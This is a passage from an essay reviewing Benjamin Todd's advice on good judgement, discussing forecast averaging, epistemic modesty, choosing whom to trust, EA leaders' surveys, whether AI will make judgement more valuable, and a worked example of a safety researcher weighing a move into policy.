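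But the mean forecast won't necessarily beat most of the members. If the event happens, D and E both do better than the mean. Over many questions, the result depends on whether the same people keep doing better. If three events all happened, and D, E and F took turns saying 20%, 70% and 90%, each would have an average error of 0.247, and the mean forecast would beat them all with 0.16. But if D said 90% every time, D would always beat the mean.

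Todd's claim that the average beats most individuals is about how people's errors are distributed in practice. He attributes it to Tetlock's work but gives no figures. The tournament's figures support the claim but don't quite show it. Mellers and colleagues report that individuals were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, on average, while Tetlock and colleagues give 86% for the project's best method of combining forecasts. But that method was much more sophisticated than a plain average and, among other things, pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

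### Should Adam listen to Beatrice?

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), which Todd recommends, argues that people should almost always give their own opinion no more weight than the opinion of any other equally reliable person. In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice only 40%. A stranger who knew this would have no reason to favour either of them, and should be 60% sure. Lewis thinks Adam should be 60% sure too, because Adam's 80% already takes his reasons into account, and using them again to favour his own estimate would count them twice.

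Lewis thinks people who disagree with experts should move nearly all the way to the experts' view, because their own opinion adds little to it, just as a sundial adds nothing for someone who has an atomic clock. He thinks anyone who believes they have found an argument the experts missed should show it to the experts and see whether they are persuaded.

Splitting the difference makes sense for Adam and Beatrice because they have the same evidence. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* prefers to multiply the odds, which would suit people with different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, then one examines only a tree's leaves and the other only its bark, and each becomes 80% sure that it is an oak. Each now has odds of 4 to 1. If the two clues are independent, multiplying these odds gives 16 to 1, or about 94%, while averaging would leave them at 80%. This helps explain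 why making a combined forecast more extreme can be a good idea.

A common objection to modesty is that if everyone defers, nobody finds anything out. Todd raises this point himself, and says people still need to form their own impressions on broad issues so that the average is well informed. Another commenter simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time, where each guess combined the crowd's average so far with the person's own observation. The more weight people gave the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. When they gave it 78% of the weight, which was roughly the best level for individual accuracy, each new guess moved the average only 22% as far as an independent guess would have.

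Lewis replies that people can keep two numbers. Adam can put the tree at 80% on his own view of the evidence, but at 60% all things considered. He should tell others the first number and act on the second. If Beatrice announces 60% instead of her own 40%, and a third person, Charlie, independently thinks 40%, the average of the three is 60% rather than 53%, because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Keeping two numbers also lets a researcher spend years on an idea while admitting it is probably wrong.

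A defender of Lewis could reply that modesty about beliefs doesn't require everyone to work on the same things, and I think this answers the objection about research.

Todd is less willing to defer on subjects where people have a lot of information that others lack, such as their own choice of career. Lewis makes a similar exception for personal tastes and circumstances. For example, Adam knows better than Beatrice which music helps him work. But someone who knows they would love a job may not know any better than others how many applicants get one.

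Todd adds that acting on a contrarian view can be worthwhile if the possible gains are much larger than the losses. One can do this while agreeing with the experts about the odds. A funder who agrees with them that a project has a 10% chance of success should still consider it if success would be worth fifty times the cost.

### Choosing whom to trust

A harder problem for Lewis is how to decide who the experts are. He imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most experts on explosives would have said no, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Choosing which group to trust requires some understanding of the question, which deference was supposed to make unnecessary. Lewis admits that this makes strong modesty less effective, though he thinks it often still works better than studying the physics oneself.

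Lewis's best-known opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks experts do badly in a fair number of fields because of poor incentives. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis says Yudkowsky's view also requires outsiders to reliably identify these fields. Lewis doubts they can, and says even good contrarians are wrong more often than right. Other commenters dispute his reading of the contrarians' record. A scored list of contrarian predictions would help settle the question, but neither side offers one.

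In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a way to get better at choosing whom to trust. He says that 99% of what he believes depends on trusting others, but he occasionally suspends that trust and digs into a question until he can keep up with experts on a narrow part of it.

One such question was whether insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual case rests on randomised trials. According to a Cochrane review of these trials, nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials, and learned that some researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, so mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide. He and his colleagues then looked for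 data on both problems and visited places where charities were handing out nets. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case the supposed data were estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria.

He reached roughly the usual conclusion, with more doubts, but he says most such investigations leave him much less confident.

Because this takes far too long to do for every question, Karnofsky investigates a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about it, and trusts them more on the rest. He cares more about whether they are thoughtful and responsive than whether they agree with him, since he may have misunderstood the part he studied. This could help with Lewis's problem, because someone who can't assess all of physics may still be able to check one step of a physicist's argument. But the method assumes that people who reason well about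 one part of a subject also reason well about the others. Karnofsky considers it the most useful practice he has found for understanding the world, though his only evidence is his own experience.

A much easier version is to look up what someone actually said when a critic attacks them for it. Karnofsky is often surprised by how unfair the critic's account is.

### Does a team need overconfident people?

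Todd notes that the best habits for an individual may not be the best for a team. A team may want some members who argue for new ideas that are probably wrong, or who challenge a consensus that is probably right. Overconfident people may find this easier.

But their colleagues also have to use their forecasts. If two members give a project a 30% chance and its advocate says 80%, the average is 47%. If the advocate has no better information than the others, the team will overrate the project. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the advocate's overconfidence may also spread to the rest of the team without anyone noticing.

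Lewis's two numbers help avoid this because an advocate can make the strongest case for an idea and still give an honest forecast. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own views on economic policy independently of the consensus but says that if he were dictator, he should implement the consensus policy. Lewis concedes that many people may not be able to devote their careers to ideas they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. If so, he thinks their colleagues should try to limit the damage from overconfidence rather than celebrate it.

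## Why does judgement matter in career advice and AI-safety strategy?

Improving judgement takes effort, and in many jobs there are easier ways to get good results. Engineers can use tested formulas, anthropologists can use standard research methods, and anyone with plenty of data can fit a statistical model. Start-up founders can try something, see whether it brings in revenue, and adjust. In his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd says founders with "so-so judgement" can still arrive at a good strategy this way. He thinks people who want to do a lot of good usually have less of this kind of guidance.

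Todd's extreme case is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so researchers can't compare past cases to see which precautions worked. They can collect data on risk factors, such as wars and smaller disasters, but they still have to judge how much they can learn from it about an event that has never happened. The field is also new, so newcomers can't just learn an established method and apply it.

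In 2025 Todd added that some ways of helping do far more good than others. Suppose a funder must choose between two projects, one of which does ten times as much good as the other. A funder who picks the better one 60% of the time does 16% more good, on average, than one who tosses a coin. If the better project did 20% more good than the other, the same skill would add just 2%.

This is a good argument for wanting good judgement, but it doesn't show that anyone has it. Poor feedback makes good judgement more necessary, but also harder to learn and recognise. Founders find out within months if their product doesn't sell, while someone who funds the wrong research on pandemics may never discover the mistake.

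The contrast with start-ups is also only partial, because both kinds of work include some decisions that get quick feedback and others that don't. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), Todd uses building a company as an example of work with many judgement calls, no obviously correct answers, and results that take years. A founder can quickly learn whether customers will pay for a new feature, but not whether he or she should have started a different company. Likewise, a charity that works on existential risk can soon tell whether a new employee writes well, even if it never learns whether its reports made anyone safer.

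### What leaders said they wanted

Todd also cites the 2020 EA Leaders Forum survey, which asked leaders in effective altruism what traits they would most like to see in new members over the next five years. Good judgement averaged 5.8, ahead of analytical intelligence (5.1), an entrepreneurial mindset (5.0) and independent thinking (5.0). Ambition (3.3) and creativity (3.1) came last.

Todd doesn't give the scale or the number of respondents, but the forum was small. In *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, he put its size at about 30 people in 2019. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, the organisers of the 2019 survey said the attendees leaned towards longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-run future, and weren't representative of the movement. By Todd's argument, people who work on the distant future should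 value judgement more than most, because they get the least feedback.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked 25 people at a similar gathering to rate traits from 1 to 7. Good judgement again came out near the top, this time alongside altruism and honesty. Analytical intelligence, second in 2020, was now among the lower-rated traits. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on the movement's branding and funding, so the group was probably quite different from the one in 2020. It is somewhat reassuring that both groups rated judgement highly, even though much of the rest of the ranking changed.

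It is less clear what the respondents meant by judgement. When Todd announced his article on a forum for effective altruists, a commenter pointed out that judgement in the ordinary sense, unlike the other traits on the list, is useful in every job. If respondents had that sense in mind, it would be unsurprising that judgement came first.

Todd replied that the survey had included his definition, though he didn't know how many people had absorbed it. From conversations, he had the impression that most people in the movement use "judgement" in a sense narrower than the dictionary definition, but perhaps broader than his. As evidence beyond the survey, he said that people in effective altruism often discuss how to assess judgement when hiring, and do so more than people in most other fields, except perhaps some kinds of investing.

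Owen Cotton-Barratt had filled in the survey, and his recollection supports the commenter. He said he had in mind something close to the broad definition he gave in *"Good judgement" and its components*. He didn't remember paying much attention to the definition in brackets, which he probably took as a rough description of what everyone already meant. He is the only respondent whose interpretation we know. The survey is decent evidence that leaders want people who decide well, but weak evidence that they want calibration in particular.

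Todd's evidence from the wider job market has the same problem. In 2017, 80,000 Hours used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data to find which skills the most attractive jobs most often require, and "judgement and decision making" came first. But the Bureau uses the broad definition that Todd rejects elsewhere in the article. The ranking also can't show that better judgement gets people better jobs, since senior jobs tend to be attractive and involve many decisions regardless of how good the holder's judgement is.

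### Is there still a "funding overhang"?

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours also says the movement needs people with unusually good and trusted judgement, who can set an organisation's strategy or make large grants. He says such people are especially scarce "due to the funding overhang", meaning that the movement had more money than people who could use it well.

The phrase was still there in August 2026, but Todd had given it up years earlier. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he recalled arguing in 2015 that funding had grown faster than the number of people, and said that large investment returns had since added to the money available. A few months later, in notes on an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he called his references to an overhang "probably a mistake", because people took them to mean that raising money was easy.

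In *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (2022), Todd explains that more money is always useful but becomes less so as the best projects get funded. He prefers to talk about a bar, the cost-effectiveness a project must reach to deserve support. He estimated that in 2015 the bar for charities GiveWell recommends was about 10 times the value of giving cash to poor people, compared with about 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. For work on the long-term future, he guessed that the bar fell from 10 units to 2 and then rose to 3.

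The notes on the 2021 talk also show how hard such judgements are. Todd cited the success of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as another reason to aim high. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours later revised some of its advice.

Something like the original claim does seem true of AI safety in 2026. A grantmaker who had just left Coefficient Giving estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI-safety grants. They had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass a billion in 2026, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. He had regularly seen promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them. He was trying to persuade people to become grantmakers, and he had low confidence in his headcount. But even if there are twice as many grantmakers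 as he thought, each one's judgement affects a lot of money.

### Will AI make judgement more valuable?

Todd's later career advice gives another reason why judgement matters. *How to get good at something useful*, part of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, lists "prioritisation, forecasting, and decision-making" among six skills that are useful in almost any job and likely to become more valuable as AI improves.

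Todd gives two reasons. The first comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and changes to make a good grade more likely next time. This works very well for mathematics and coding, because a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to what Todd calls messy, long-horizon work, such as setting an organisation's strategy, where the instructions are vague, people disagree about what counts as success, and the results take years.

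Second, judgement complements AI. If AI makes it easy to carry out ten projects, choosing the right ten matters more. Todd compares this to American bank clerks after cash machines arrived. Clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. Clerks spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking took over much of the rest of the job, and the number of clerks fell.

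Todd's first reason doesn't really apply to forecasting. A developer can ask an AI system about events that happened after its training cutoff, score the answers as the Good Judgment Project scored people's forecasts, and reward the system for accuracy. By Todd's test, short-range forecasting should be one of the easier parts of judgement for AI to learn.

Choosing the right questions is harder to grade than forecasting, so people may keep an advantage over AI there for longer. Unfortunately, most of Todd's advice is about forecasting, the part of judgement that AI developers can most easily train.

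He also expects "research taste", the ability to choose which scientific problems to work on, to become more valuable. This also depends on how soon results arrive. Many machine-learning experiments finish within hours, so a developer can check whether a model chose informative ones and train it to choose better. Developers can't get feedback that quickly on a decision to spend ten years on a new field.

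Todd warned in 2025 that AI was improving quickly at messy, long-horizon tasks and might overtake most people at them relatively soon. He said then that it could do software tasks of about an hour. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described it as very good at tasks of several hours. He reported that many of the people with the best records of forecasting AI had told him there could be a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He said Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. An AI system that does research by itself has to decide what to try next, so taking these forecasts seriously means expecting the advantage of human research taste to be short-lived, at least in AI.

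This is a reason to doubt that judgement will keep rising in value for a whole career. It can still be worth learning, because it takes only hours to start and people who use AI for advice still need to decide what to ask and how far to trust the answers.

The same guide lists AI governance and strategy as a specialist skill, which involves studying the possible effects of AI and how governments, philanthropists and others should respond. Todd says few people have more than a couple of years' experience in it, so a newcomer can reach the forefront fairly quickly. But this also means hardly anyone in the field has a long record by which others could assess their judgement.

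### Good researchers and good strategists

Without such records, people often look to successful researchers. Neel Nanda argues in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (March 2025) that they do this too much. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. After his talks, people ask him whether this research will help make AI safe, or whether any of it matters if some companies ignore safety, and he thinks they take his answers far too seriously.

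His main reason is feedback. An interpretability researcher can test an idea with an experiment and often learn quickly that it was wrong. Someone with a mistaken view of how governments will respond to advanced AI might hold it for years without finding decisive evidence against it. Nanda thinks some researchers do well because they get so much feedback, and do much worse without it.

Strategy also requires knowledge that a research career doesn't necessarily provide. Nanda's examples include:

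- what future AI systems will be able to do, and what their psychology will be like;
- the politics and economics around AI, such as whether a government will start a Manhattan Project to build it;
- which safety measures companies and governments will adopt, and how much extra cost they will accept;
- which companies are likely to get there first, and whether there will be a clear "first" at all;
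- how likely a catastrophe is to come from losing control of AI, from misuse, from accidents or from wider social changes.

A strategist needs some technical knowledge, but Nanda thinks it is enough to notice when they are deeply confused, or to have experts nearby who will notice for them. Being able to write efficient code matters much less.

He makes a partial exception for groundbreaking research, especially when someone has done it more than once, because it takes clear thinking about difficult problems. But he says this shows that a person can pursue an ambitious research goal, not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter once very powerful AI arrives. He isn't entirely consistent about how much a research record is worth, calling it "weak evidence" of strategic skill in his summary and "moderate evidence" in the main text.

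One commenter objected that this depends on the kind of research. Interpretability has unusually fast feedback, while people who study politics or the social effects of AI have to reason without it and may become better strategists as a result. This limits Nanda's argument but doesn't contradict it. Another commenter raised a more serious objection, asking whom else a layperson should listen to. If even researchers can't reliably tell who is good at strategy, a respected researcher may be the best guide available. Another commenter concluded that people should perhaps keep listening to the same experts but be much less sure of what they hear.

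An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose one in ten people in the field has good strategic judgement, and those people are twice as likely as the others to be excellent researchers. About 18% of excellent researchers would then have good strategic judgement, compared with 10% of the field as a whole, but more than four in five would still lack it.

Nanda said in the comments that he had no great way to identify good strategists. He looks for people who have made successful predictions that weren't obvious, and gives extra credit to those whose views he once thought ridiculous but later accepted. He also looks for people with a coherent picture of the world, though he says this gives more false positives. The commenter who defended social scientists suggested influence over government policy as another sign, but Nanda replied that political influence is a very different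 skill.

Todd advises people to learn many others' views well enough to argue for them, then form an overall view that takes them all into account. He thinks forming one's own view from scratch is valuable but somewhat overrated. But he also says that people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most. Ten researchers who have lunch together may hold only two or three independent opinions. Someone who follows his advice should therefore look for people in different circles and ask each of them what they thought before they heard the others.

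### What strategy work involves

Coefficient Giving's staff have tried to answer strategic questions more directly through what they call worldview investigations, which are reports on questions such as when AI will be able to transform the economy or how hard it will be to make such AI safe. Each report ends with a numerical best guess, even though the author knows that much of it rests on thin evidence. The reports on when transformative AI might arrive total about 355,000 words.

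The staff's advice to would-be investigators has a lot in common with Todd's. Investigators should tackle the important question itself rather than an easier related one, show rough drafts to others early, and explain how confident they are in each claim and why. But the most useful analyses often took one to five years of full-time work, whereas Todd's readers can do calibration training in an afternoon.

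The person who gave this advice doubted that short papers do much for strategy on their own. With Saif Khan's papers on the computer chip supply chain, for example, he couldn't tell whether Khan was making real progress until about the eighth paper, some two years in. A commenter thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, because Khan had published his work in pieces that other people could criticise before he built on them. The adviser replied that publishing in pieces rarely works unless the same person or team writes the whole series, because much of what they learn is never written down.

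They may both be right about Khan, since one person wrote the papers and many could criticise them. The commenter has a good point about strategy in general. If a mistake won't become apparent for ten years, criticism from other people is the main feedback available, and it helps to get some before writing 100,000 words.

So far, these efforts haven't produced agreement. The same author observed that even people in effective altruism who focus on existential risk from AI disagree widely about when powerful AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve, how hard it will be to control, and what success would look like. If one careful person puts a risk at 5% and another puts it at 80%, they can't both be close to the truth. So people who sound equally thoughtful can differ greatly in accuracy, and nobody yet knows which of them to believe.

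### Leaving research for policy

Suppose a technical AI safety researcher is wondering whether to move into AI policy. The first ability in Todd's account of good judgement is focusing on the right question. She needs to know what she would achieve in each job over the next few years. Whether policy is more important than research is too broad a question, because she isn't choosing for the whole field.

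In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd suggests considering three scenarios: AI automates AI research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. He thinks young people should usually plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest one, because they become much more useful with experience. Established people gain less from waiting and can concentrate on the near term. Someone in between can look for a plan that works reasonably well on both short and longer timelines.

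She then takes the outside view. Todd says it is quite possible to move into policy and similar roles within a couple of months, and gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy, and went on to lead AI policy at a British think tank. But Todd chose her as an example because her career went well. The researcher would learn more by asking several policy organisations how many technical people they have hired, and how many were doing well two years later.

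Suppose their answers lead her to estimate a 30% chance that she would be very good at policy. She counts a year of her current research as worth 1, and guesses that a year in policy would be worth 3 if she is very good at it and 0.5 if she isn't. She could also arrange a three-month secondment, then choose whichever job suits her better.

| Plan | Value over one year | Value over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
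| Stay in research | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Move to policy now | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Try policy for three months, then choose | 1.5 | 4.7 |

The trial does best over both periods, assuming that three months is long enough to tell whether she is very good at policy and that she can return to her old job. It also protects her against overconfidence. If her real chance of being very good at policy were 15%, moving immediately would be worth 2.6 over three years, less than staying, while the trial would still be worth 3.8.

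She should write down the 30% before she starts, along with some forecasts she can check during the secondment, such as whether her manager will use her first briefing without major changes. She knows better than other people which work she enjoys, but her manager will probably be a better judge of her briefings.

She can use the three-month trial in a policy team to replace some of her judgement with feedback, as a founder does by watching revenue. But she can't learn from it whether good briefings make a catastrophe less likely. To judge that, she would have to follow Nanda's advice and start by finding a thoughtful person who thinks policy work is a waste of her time.
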